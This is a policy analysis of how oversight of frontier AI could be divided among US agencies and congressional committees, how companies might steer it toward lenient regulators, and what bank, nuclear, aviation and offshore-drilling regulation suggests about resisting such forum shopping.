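The agencies that now share oversight of frontier AI answer to different congressional committees. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees NIST and the FTC, the Banking Committee handles export controls, and the Intelligence Committee oversees the director of national intelligence. In the House, the Science Committee's bill would keep the testing unit inside NIST, which that committee oversees. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the rival Energy and Commerce Committee, has backed a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). King's study of committee jurisdictions would predict this early competition for a new field.

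A Senate select committee on AI would be one way around these divisions. The Senate can create one by resolution to deal with a single subject. The main issue is whether it could write legislation, since many select committees can only investigate and issue reports. The Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, can also send bills to the full Senate.

An investigative committee would take little jurisdiction from existing committees. It could question Cairncross, Kessler and Clayton together about why the evaluations stopped, but other committees would still decide which agency gets authority. A committee with legislative power could settle that question in one bill, but it would take jurisdiction that the Commerce and Banking committees have good reason to defend. Its members would gain expertise by working on one subject, but AI companies would have fewer senators to win over.

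Congress faced a similar problem when it created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. The department combined 22 agencies, but the committees that had overseen them kept much of their authority, and the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. The House set up a select committee for the department and made it permanent in 2005, after a fight with the chairs who stood to lose jurisdiction. Several of the older committees still kept some jurisdiction over the department.

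## How the assignment of frontier AI oversight could be gamed

Rivalry between committees gives companies one way to influence who oversees frontier AI, and there are at least five others. In the table, "observed" means something has happened, "attempted" means somebody has proposed or tried it without success so far, and "hypothetical" means there is no public evidence that anyone has tried it. Officials and legislators can open these routes for their own reasons, so the last column lists what companies have publicly asked for.

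| Route | Status | Public requests from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Give authority to a department that promotes the industry | Attempted | OpenAI proposed the Commerce Department in 2025 |
| Create an office without money or staff | Attempted | None known |
| Replace state laws with a weak federal ceiling | Attempted | Several companies have asked for preemption |
| Set thresholds that officials may only raise | Attempted | None known |
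| Move oversight into classified channels | Observed | None known |
| Steer a bill to a friendly committee | Hypothetical | None known |

### Commerce as the only gate

All the main proposals in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which has a legal duty to promote American business. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have given the testing unit a similar conflict between promoting AI and overseeing it. The unit's five purposes included keeping the United States in the lead in AI research and speeding up AI adoption, as well as measuring and reducing national security risks.

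The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, left out that list but made the choice of department more important. Under the U.S. House text, an emergency order from the commerce secretary would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If another agency tried, the developer could sue. If a company persuaded the secretary not to act, no other federal official could restrict its model on those grounds.

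The clause also has the respectable purpose of making the government follow a fair procedure. A first order would last at most 45 days. To extend it, the secretary would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Anthropic had no such protection in June, when the department used export law to restrict its models. But the clause covers only orders based on catastrophic risk, so officials could try to avoid it by giving another reason, such as use by a foreign military.

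### An office that starts with nothing

The July bill would give its under secretary 180 days to write the main regulations but authorises no budget. Sponsors often leave funding to the appropriations committees, so the omission is only weak evidence that anyone wanted the office to fail. OpenAI, by contrast, called for a stronger testing unit in June 2026.

An empty office would do more damage if state laws had already been preempted. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for private assessors would take years to develop. Large developers would have up to a year to publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor. Even if the first IVO got its licence on the day the regulations were due, its assessments would not become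 compulsory until about 18 months after the bill became law. Lawmakers could close this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working.

### Attempts to displace state AI laws

In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure in July by a vote of 99 to 1. President Trump then tried to reach a similar result without Congress through his order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which assigned tasks to several parts of the government.

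| Body | Task under the order |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court |
| Commerce Department | List burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that have them |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state ones |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers |
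| White House advisers | Draft a law to replace state rules with a national framework |

An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, and Congress had given neither commission specific authority over AI models. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether laws written for telephone networks or dishonest advertising give the commissions that authority. The broadband money gave the administration leverage that did not depend on winning in court, because a state might drop a bill to avoid losing its grant. The order matched what several companies wanted, but it also shows officials looking for agencies whose existing powers might serve a new purpose.

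Congress returned to the question in 2026. Representative Lori Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for the three-year freeze in the June draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Each later version of her proposal displaced less state law.

| | June draft | July FRONTIER Act | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Any aimed specifically at developing AI models | Those on developers' disclosures, outside audits and incident reports | No stronger state laws |
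| Duration | Three years | Permanent | Not applicable |
| Left to the states | General laws, common-law claims, and rules that apply from a model's release onward | General laws, rules for businesses that use AI, child protection, and the state's own use of AI | Stronger laws, as well as general ones |

The July bill was narrower than the June draft but had no expiry date. In the June draft, the private audit requirement and the freeze would both have lapsed after three years, forcing Congress to reconsider them together. Under the July bill, the states would have had to persuade Congress to restore their powers.

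The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, argued that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. This is a reasonable argument for incident reports, since a developer that loses control of a model should not have to fill in several different forms while dealing with the incident. The argument is weaker for safety standards, because a developer can usually satisfy several states by following the strictest one, unless their rules conflict.

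Some of the July bill's wording went beyond catastrophic risk. It would have stopped states from requiring developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum level of harm. It might therefore have overridden a state law requiring the developer of a medical chatbot to report patient injuries, although a reporting law for all medical products would have survived. ARI warned about this kind of overreach. The bill barred only "new substantive obligations", so a state could argue that duties already in force were not new. However, the sponsors' summary listed the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws among those the bill would override.

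The preemption clause was not written to depend on the federal duties that were supposed to replace state law. If a court had struck down the federal disclosure rules as a violation of free speech, the ban on state disclosure rules could have remained in force.

In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding safety standards and a federal floor that states could exceed. In a letter published by ARI (2026), it said government, rather than AI companies, should set the standards. By December, Hashim and colleagues reported, the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all left stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, a Republican, had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said they were still talking. Preemption may have been a condition of his support, in which case it could return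 when negotiators need Republican votes.

### How California and New York treat federal rules

States can reduce duplication without giving up their authority. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets the state's emergency office accept a federal standard for reporting serious incidents if it is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it breaks California law if it fails to do so. The office must withdraw its acceptance if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

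New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, including a similar option to use federal incident-reporting standards. In both states, the option covers incident reports but leaves the other duties in place.

In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Developers could then have replaced binding state duties with a voluntary agreement, choosing their supervisor much as a bank does when it chooses a charter.

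### Thresholds that only go up

A company can also escape a regulator by falling outside its coverage. The July bill applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The under secretary could raise but never lower this threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds for audits and IVO assessments.

This conflicts with another of the bill's instructions, to set thresholds that cover models that pose a catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and chips. Suppose the computing needed to reach a dangerous capability halves every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need one-eighth as many in three years, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. Its developer would have no obligations under the bill, and only Congress could change that.

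Letting officials raise thresholds makes sense because, as computing gets cheaper, universities and start-ups may cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer unusual. But this does not explain why officials should be unable to lower thresholds. California's law starts with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and from 2027 a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions, in either direction.

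The July bill closed one gap in the June draft but widened another. The June draft exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, even if it had trained one of the world's most powerful models. The July bill applies its basic reporting duties to every developer above the computing threshold. But it also raised the revenue threshold for requiring an IVO from $500 million a year to $5 billion over three years, and added a spending test. A laboratory with few customers could spend $30 billion of its investors' money without ever needing an IVO.

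A company might also try to divide its business. The July bill counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, but it defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition omits a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might interpret the clause more broadly. California avoids the problem by covering both direct and indirect control.

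### Secret tests and chosen committees

Some oversight has already moved into classified channels. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency has been responsible for judging models against a secret threshold, and the Commerce Department's testing unit has stopped publishing its evaluations. The administration made these decisions, and there is no public evidence that a company requested them. Not every company would benefit from secrecy, because a developer whose model did well would lose an independent endorsement.

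Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of how a model helps attackers would help other attackers. Secrecy is less dangerous when someone outside the agency can check the decision. Under the July bill, the secretary would have to publish final orders against a model, with redactions, but would not have to publish the first order, which could stop a model for 45 days. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The June draft would have exempted the audits from freedom-of-information requests, giving the public less access to them.

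A company could influence which committee handles a bill by persuading its sponsors to amend one statute instead of another, or to remove subjects under an unfriendly committee's jurisdiction. The July bill kept the June draft's provisions on Commerce Department oversight and dropped those on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. It would send notices of emergency orders to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both Judiciary committees, but not to the House Science Committee, which oversees the testing unit. A shorter bill is also easier to pass, so the cuts are weak evidence that the sponsors were trying to influence which committee would handle the bill, and no evidence that a company persuaded them to.

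### What the companies have asked for

Companies have been much more open about state law than about which agency should regulate them.

| Company | On the federal regulator | On state law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A voluntary scheme under the Commerce Department (2025); a stronger testing unit (2026) | Relief from state frontier laws for developers that join the federal scheme (2025) |
| Anthropic | More federal testing of models (2025); power to block a model through a court (2026 draft bill) | Opposed the ten-year freeze and backed SB 53 (2025); would override some state laws (2026 draft bill) |
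| Google | Existing agencies for each industry, with NIST as a technical centre (2023) | Federal preemption of state laws on frontier models (2025) |
| Microsoft | A new agency to license the most capable models (2023) | Lobbied for the ten-year freeze, according to the *Financial Times* (2025) |
| Meta | No clear public preference | Opposes a patchwork of state rules and lobbied for the freeze, according to the same newspaper (2025) |

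Some of these positions have changed. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". These shifts could reflect changes in commercial interests, the political climate or views about the technology.

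Anthropic's position on state AI laws also appears to have changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ten-year freeze on them "too blunt an instrument". The company's leaked draft bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

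Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than under present law. That depends on how much present law allows. The government got Anthropic's models withdrawn in June by relying on a reading of export law that no court has tested. The draft would give the government a slower power with a firmer legal basis. The draft is good evidence that Anthropic prefers a limited regulator, but it also proposes a power over Anthropic's own models that no statute clearly provides.

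### Lobbying and election spending

Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying for 2025, compared with about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft spent around $10 million and Google somewhat more. These totals include lobbying on taxes, privacy, competition law and other issues, so the larger companies spent less on AI lobbying than the totals suggest.

The sums for elections are larger and easier to connect to state law.

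| Group | Money | Main AI backers | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman | One national framework instead of differing state laws |
| Meta's political groups | $65 million planned for 2026 | Meta | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic in 2026 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without them |

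These amounts add up to $210 million, close to the $206 million that the crypto industry had spent on the midterms by mid-September. But the $210 million counts money raised, planned or donated, whereas the crypto figure counts spending. The groups also have different aims. Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, while Public First supports candidates who want more regulation. Brad Carson, one of Public First's leaders, is also president of ARI, so some criticism of preemption comes from people with ties to a group that an AI company funds.

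Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not establish OpenAI's position. None of this spending shows that a company obtained a particular regulator. Congress has not passed a preemption law, and the latest bills have moved away from what Leading the Future wanted.

### Studies of industry influence

The main academic study of capture in AI policy, Kevin Wei and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), predates most of these events. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture regulation. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and the control of information in 9. The experts worried most about missing or weak rules, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. The study usefully lists ways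 to exert influence, but interviews with a small group of experts cannot measure how often each one works.

Information given to regulators is easier to study because American agencies usually publish the comments they receive on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They asked whether businesses used better evidence to dominate the process, in which case business comments should have cited more research and technical sources than other comments did.

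In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the formal arguments to their associations, in which case a company's own comment contains only part of the evidence offered on its behalf.

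The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as earlier research had found in public health. They found no reliable difference. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of self-citation, and only ten of them were businesses.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. They did not measure whether agencies followed the comments, and a company can instead give officials its evidence in private meetings. They also left out reports attached as supplements, where some companies may put their technical material. Their business category covers firms of every kind, so the findings are weak evidence about the few that build frontier models.

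Timing also makes jurisdictional capture harder to study. An agency asks for comments after it has some authority over a subject, but lawmakers assign that authority earlier, in private drafting sessions. A better study would compare successive drafts of a bill with what each company had asked for, and check whether the changes matched companies' requests more often than other groups'. The leaked Anthropic draft makes part of that comparison possible, but most such documents stay private.

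### Expertise, stricter rules and convenient powers

Commerce may be the best-qualified department, since it already has the testing unit and NIST has long experience of writing technical standards. Companies that value this expertise should still favour Commerce if it also gets more money and the power to refuse a release. OpenAI's support for a stronger testing unit is evidence only that it would accept the money, because better testing does not require power over releases. Companies' responses to the MONITOR Act's licensing plan would show whether they accept that power too. A company that supported Commerce as a tester but opposed it as a licensing authority would probably be attracted by the department's limited powers, although it could also believe that licensing is bad policy whichever agency does it.

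Companies also sometimes ask for stricter rules. Anthropic supported California's law, which it would have to obey, and Microsoft proposed licences for models like those it was helping to develop. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, offers an explanation based on self-interest, close to George Stigler's. He argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies, which can shape the rules and afford to comply. He would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for negligence and fraud.

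This explanation fits a licensing system better than it fits the FRONTIER Act. A licence required of every developer would keep out small competitors, but the July bill puts its heaviest duties on about five of the largest companies. A new competitor would not need an IVO until it was very large. General law is also weaker against catastrophic harm, because a lawsuit comes after the injury and the damages could exceed the company's assets.

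Officials' search for convenient powers explains several events better than industry influence does. The administration used export law against Anthropic because it had no statute for withdrawing a dangerous model, and Anthropic, an AI company, could hardly have wanted that result. The administration turned to the communications and trade commissions because Congress had refused to preempt state laws. In that case the administration and much of the industry wanted the same thing, so the order itself doesn't establish which of them was leading. Drafts of the order, or records of meetings with companies before December 2025, would be better evidence.

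## Institutional designs that resist forum shopping

Lawmakers can make it less rewarding for companies and officials to seek out a convenient regulator. Governments have tried limiting firms' ability to leave a supervisor, giving agencies overlapping powers, merging rival agencies, and separating safety oversight from industry promotion. Most of these designs block only one route to a convenient regulator, and they have often worked less well than their designers hoped.

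### Limits on leaving a supervisor

Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act generally bars a bank from converting between a state and a national charter while it is under a formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding about a significant problem. The *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012), by the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, explains the exception. The agency that the bank wants to join must send the bank's current supervisor a plan for fixing the problem. If the current supervisor objects within 30 days, the ban stays in place. A bank that does convert keeps its existing rating, so it cannot get the quick improvement that Rezende found after earlier switches.

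A troubled bank that once needed one agency's consent to switch supervisors now needs the consent of at least two. But the ban applies only if the old supervisor has already acted. It would probably not have stopped Colonial Bank, which left the OCC while examiners were still preparing to downgrade it. Today the OCC would have to warn the new supervisor about any order it expected to issue soon, but the warning would not block the move. For most of 2008, the ban would not have stopped Washington Mutual (WaMu) from switching either, because the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) issued no formal order and signed no memorandum until September. The law also does not cover state banks that change their federal supervisor by joining or leaving the Federal Reserve System.

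Healthy banks can still switch charters, as Congress intended. The Richmond Fed reported in 2019 that most switches since the financial crisis were by small national banks moving to state charters, partly because state regulators were closer and offered more customised treatment.

United Texas Bank used the exception in 2026. Examiners had found serious weaknesses in its controls against money laundering, and in August 2024 the Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking ordered it to fix them. The order was still in force when the bank applied for a national charter in November 2025. The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026) approved the conversion on condition that the bank accept a new order with "substantively similar" terms. Neither the Federal Reserve (2026) nor the Texas department objected. The conversion was complete by mid-June, according to Bankers Digest's *Regulatory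 Actions* (2026).

Michael Barr was the one Federal Reserve governor who dissented. He wrote in *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) that the law exists to limit "charter shopping" and that the bank had made no compelling case for an exception. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a letter published by the committee (2026) that the OCC's replacement order, announced in July, appeared to drop separate requirements on corporate governance, including board members' qualifications.

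The bank switched supervisors and may have received a lighter order. But the OCC also required it to write limits on international business into its contracts with foreign banks, so the terms were not lighter in every respect. Nobody has shown that the switch led to more money laundering. The Texas department's consent is some evidence that the move was reasonable, since the department does not answer to the president or the OCC. But it may instead have consented because it was glad to hand over a difficult bank, and a veto over exits protects the public only if the agency that holds it wants to use it.

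### Rules that follow the activity, and federal floors

Lawmakers can also assign supervisors based on what a firm does, so that it cannot change supervisors by changing its charter. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to examine large banks under any charter, along with mortgage and payday lenders that are not banks. Had that law been in force when Countrywide turned its bank into a thrift, the bank would have kept the same consumer supervisor.

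This design makes the public depend heavily on one agency. In February 2025 the CFPB's acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work, which halted the bureau's examinations of banks and non-banks. Firms can also contest how an activity is defined, as the disputes over engineered mosquitoes and football contracts showed.

A minimum federal standard stops firms from using national law to escape stricter state law. Mortgage lending is evidence of what can happen without one. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending, while many competing lenders still had to obey them. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), by Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani, estimates that the exemption raised annual lending by 11% between 2004 and 2006. House prices and employment grew faster during those years and then fell sharply.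 Mortgage delinquencies were lower in the boom but higher in the bust.

Dodd-Frank later made it harder for the OCC to override state consumer laws. But a federal floor does nothing where states have no stricter law, and it leaves firms that operate nationally with the cost of following different rules. That cost is easier to justify for consumer loans than for aircraft that cross state borders.

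### Backup powers at Washington Mutual

A second agency can protect the public if it can act when the first does not. The FDIC had such powers at WaMu, but they were hard to use, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General. In September 2006 the OTS refused the FDIC's request to join an examination, partly because the FDIC had not disagreed with the OTS's earlier findings. The OTS relented about two months later, but in 2007 it kept FDIC examiners away from the home-loan files on the grounds that reading them was examination work, not an assessment of insurance risk.

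Enforcement was even slower. The FDIC had to recommend action in writing, give the OTS 60 days to respond, and then persuade its own board, which included the OTS director. On August 11, 2008, the FDIC sent the OTS a memorandum arguing for a lower rating. If it had formally recommended enforcement that day, the 60 days would have ended on October 10, about two weeks after WaMu closed. The FDIC could skip the wait in an emergency but still needed the board's agreement.

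The FDIC also could not base WaMu's insurance premiums on its own view of the risk, because they depended largely on the OTS's rating. From January 2007 to June 2008, WaMu owed $216 million in premiums and paid $51 million after a credit that Congress had granted to older banks. The FDIC estimated that liquidating WaMu would have cost about $41.5 billion.

Corston (2010), testifying to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, agreed that the 2002 interagency agreement had restricted the FDIC too much. Its replacement gave the FDIC more information and more staff inside large, complex banks, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Approves Revised Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on its Backup Supervision Authority* (2010). Dugan (2010), the head of the OCC, supported the change but warned in *Statement of John C. Dugan* that backup examinations must not undermine the main supervisor's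 responsibility and accountability. Wutkowski reported in *FDIC grows backup role at large, risky banks* that the agreement also tried to spare banks the burden of a second set of examiners.

Better access would not have solved everything. FDIC examiners accepted WaMu's satisfactory rating until 2008 because borrowers were still repaying its riskiest loans. The FDIC also had backup powers over Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised, but the bank still failed in 2023, at an initially estimated cost to the insurance fund of $20 billion. A second agency needs to judge the risk for itself, and it is most useful when it can also get information without the first agency's permission and act without its vote.

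### Two agencies reviewing the same merger

Competition law offers a more successful example. When two American telecommunications companies want to merge, the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission reviews the effect on competition, and the Federal Communications Commission often reviews the transfer of their licences. The companies cannot choose the gentler reviewer because either review can stop the deal.

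In *Antitrust Enforcement And Sectoral Regulation* (2013), Jonathan Baker draws on his work at the FCC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. He argues that the FCC pays more attention to politics than the two antitrust agencies do because it deals with the same few large companies repeatedly. He thinks capture is mainly a threat there when an industry is united and controls the information the agency sees. Neither condition held in 2011, when AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile. A rival wireless company objected, and the Justice Department could compel the companies to produce documents and testimony, which the FCC could also use. The department sued that August, and AT&T abandoned the deal in December.

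The FCC can also make up for a weakness in antitrust law. To block a merger, the Justice Department has to prove to a judge that it would harm competition, and the judge may regard predictions about future rivals as speculation. At the FCC, the companies have to show that the merger serves the public. In 1997, after the Justice Department declined to sue over the merger of the telephone companies Bell Atlantic and NYNEX, the FCC reviewed it separately and imposed conditions.

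Baker's account rests on experience and a few cases, so it cannot show how often the second review was worthwhile. He attributes the good cooperation of those years partly to senior officials who already knew one another. He also worried that the Supreme Court was starting to leave competition questions to the specialist regulators alone.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, raise another doubt about dividing power. They cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who argues that regulators of very complicated industries may favour firms because they lack the expertise to do anything else. Splitting a small group of experts between two agencies could then make both more dependent on the industry. This is a serious concern for frontier AI, where independent evaluators are scarce.

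### Joint rules

When agencies write a rule together, firms have less to gain by moving between them. The EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration did this after *Massachusetts v. EPA* gave them overlapping powers over cars. In 2010 they issued coordinated standards for emissions and fuel economy, less than a year after President Obama announced the plan. Carmakers supported it because they could sell one fleet nationwide.

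Other joint rules have taken much longer. Five financial agencies finished the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit, in December 2013, more than two years late. Dodd-Frank also required several agencies to write a rule on bankers' bonuses by 2011, and some of them were still publishing proposals in 2024. Any agency in such a group can delay the rule, so an industry that prefers no rule needs to persuade only one of them.

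### One supervisor instead of many

Consolidation removes the choice of regulator. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the largest banks in the euro area, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets, while national authorities kept most of the smaller ones. Before starting, the ECB checked the books of 130 banks and found that they had overvalued their assets by €48 billion and that 25 were short of capital.

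*Supranational Supervision* (2022), by Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig, uses the change to compare loans to the same company from banks under ECB supervision and banks under national supervision, so that differences in borrower risk are not mistaken for differences in strictness. The ECB's banks had to hold more capital against the same borrower. National supervisors had favoured large banks, and the ECB removed much of that advantage. But the banks' risk models also became less informative under the ECB, and some risky lending moved to smaller banks that the ECB did not supervise directly. Companies that relied on ECB-supervised banks had lower sales, investment and employment.

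*Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (2020), by Carlo Altavilla, Miguel Boucinha and colleagues, is more favourable. Using credit records from 15 countries, it found that ECB supervision reduced lending to the riskiest companies and increased lending to companies with no missed payments. It attributed the improvement to more and better supervisory staff rather than to the ECB's different incentives. If that is right, some national supervisors might have improved by hiring more staff, without giving up their authority.

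The United States ran a smaller test when it abolished the OTS and moved its thrifts to other supervisors. Leuz and João Granja, who noted that evidence on the economic trade-offs of stricter supervision was limited, found that the former OTS thrifts were supervised more strictly and then increased their small-business lending by about 10%, which suggests that removing a lenient supervisor need not reduce credit.

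Britain shows that a single regulator can also be lenient. By 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had replaced nine regulators, so a British bank could not change regulators without leaving the country. In September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The FSA's own review the following year found that it had put the bank on a three-year review cycle without setting a programme to reduce the bank's risks.

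Northern Rock could not switch from the FSA to another British regulator, but the FSA worried that business would move to New York. Its statute required it to consider the country's competitive position, and in 2005 Prime Minister Tony Blair complained publicly that companies saw the FSA as a hindrance. Parliament replaced it with two regulators in 2013, and in 2023 required both to help promote growth and competitiveness as a secondary aim.

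The ECB took over supervision soon after a banking crisis, with new staff and a chance to inspect the banks first. The FSA grew during a boom, under political pressure to regulate lightly. These differences probably explain their records better than the number of supervisors does. The European Union's AI Office has a central position like the ECB's but far fewer staff, with 36 people evaluating models.

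### The Atomic Energy Commission

Another reform assigns the duties of promoting an industry and regulating it to separate agencies. The Atomic Energy Commission had both duties from 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. In 1974 Congress gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved research and development to what later became the Department of Energy.

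At first the split changed the regulator's structure more than its behaviour. The NRC inherited its predecessor's safety staff, rules and habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission found that the NRC still had some of the old promotional attitude and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Operator training and emergency planning changed a good deal after the accident, five years after the split. Congress had also abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the industry's most powerful group of supporters in the legislature, in 1977.

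Separation also has a drawback if the safety agency gets no credit when useful products reach the market. Nuclear companies have complained for decades about slow and expensive licensing. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. This is milder than a duty to promote the industry, but it moves the agency partway back toward one.

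### The FAA after 1996

Congress changed the FAA's mandate without splitting the agency. The 1958 law that created the FAA gave it a duty to promote civil aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of protecting a young airline. That October, Congress removed most of the promotional wording and made safety the highest priority. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text said they intended only to address public doubts about a conflict of interest, not to change how the FAA worked.

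Later events suggest that the 1996 law changed little. In 2003 the FAA began an initiative that treated airlines as customers. In 2006 and 2007 Southwest flew dozens of aircraft that had missed inspections for cracks, and an FAA supervisor let it continue. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee found that the FAA had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The law changed neither the delegation to Boeing nor the FAA's shortage of specialists.

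American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. A close relationship between an agency and an industry does not always make products unsafe, especially when accidents would scare away customers. Parrillo found that airlines and nuclear operators rarely sue their safety regulators. Industries in this position may see the regulator as a source of credible guarantees, and they tend to seek influence less openly than through lawsuits. A low number of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence of either good regulation or capture.

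### Splitting the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service leased offshore oil fields, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and enforced drilling safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. The interior secretary split the agency within eighteen months, giving leasing, safety and revenue to separate offices.

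Moss and Carpenter draw on work by Christopher Carrigan that complicates the common view that capture caused the disaster. Oil companies did influence the agency, but so did voters and elected legislators, who had given it goals that were hard to reconcile. A government that wants more oil revenue can weaken safety enforcement without any pressure from the industry.

More changed here than at the FAA. The new safety bureau hired inspectors and wrote stricter rules, including a 2016 rule on controlling wells. But the Government Accountability Office reported that year that the bureau still investigated and enforced under policies from before the disaster. In 2019 the Trump administration loosened the well rule. The safety and leasing bureaus still answered to the same interior secretary, so a secretary who wanted more drilling could direct both.

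It is hard to know how much of the change came from the split. Moss and Carpenter describe a study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that mine-safety regulators became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. A shocking accident offshore might have produced much of the same effect without the split. In all three cases, the separation probably mattered less than staff, political leadership and the memory of an accident. Its clearest benefit is that the head of a safety agency no longer has to choose between safety and another legal duty, and so has less excuse for neglecting safety.

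### Money and staff

In these cases, which agency receives authority matters as much as how authority is divided. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects most of its budget from the firms it supervises, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did, but a reactor owner cannot take its fees to another federal regulator.

A regulator that does not rely on firms for funding can still rely on politicians for it. Congress funded the CFPB from the Federal Reserve's earnings so that legislators could not threaten its budget every year. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but in 2025 Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses.

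Regulators need a source of knowledge outside the industry. Moss and Carpenter report Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's finding that the more independent federal agencies had built up their own scientific expertise. McCarty suggests giving regulators training and careers that do not depend on the firms they oversee. Long bans on regulators moving to industry are harder to defend. Baker thinks that firms hire former officials mainly for their skill, and he cites a study of the SEC in which the prospect of such jobs led lawyers to work harder on enforcement. A ban could also discourage AI specialists from joining the government.

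An agency also needs the power to demand information, because even an honest, well-paid evaluator can be misinformed if it relies on what a developer offers. Random assignment of evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment, prevents firms from choosing their evaluators but does not help those evaluators work out what to examine.

### Open meetings and protected findings

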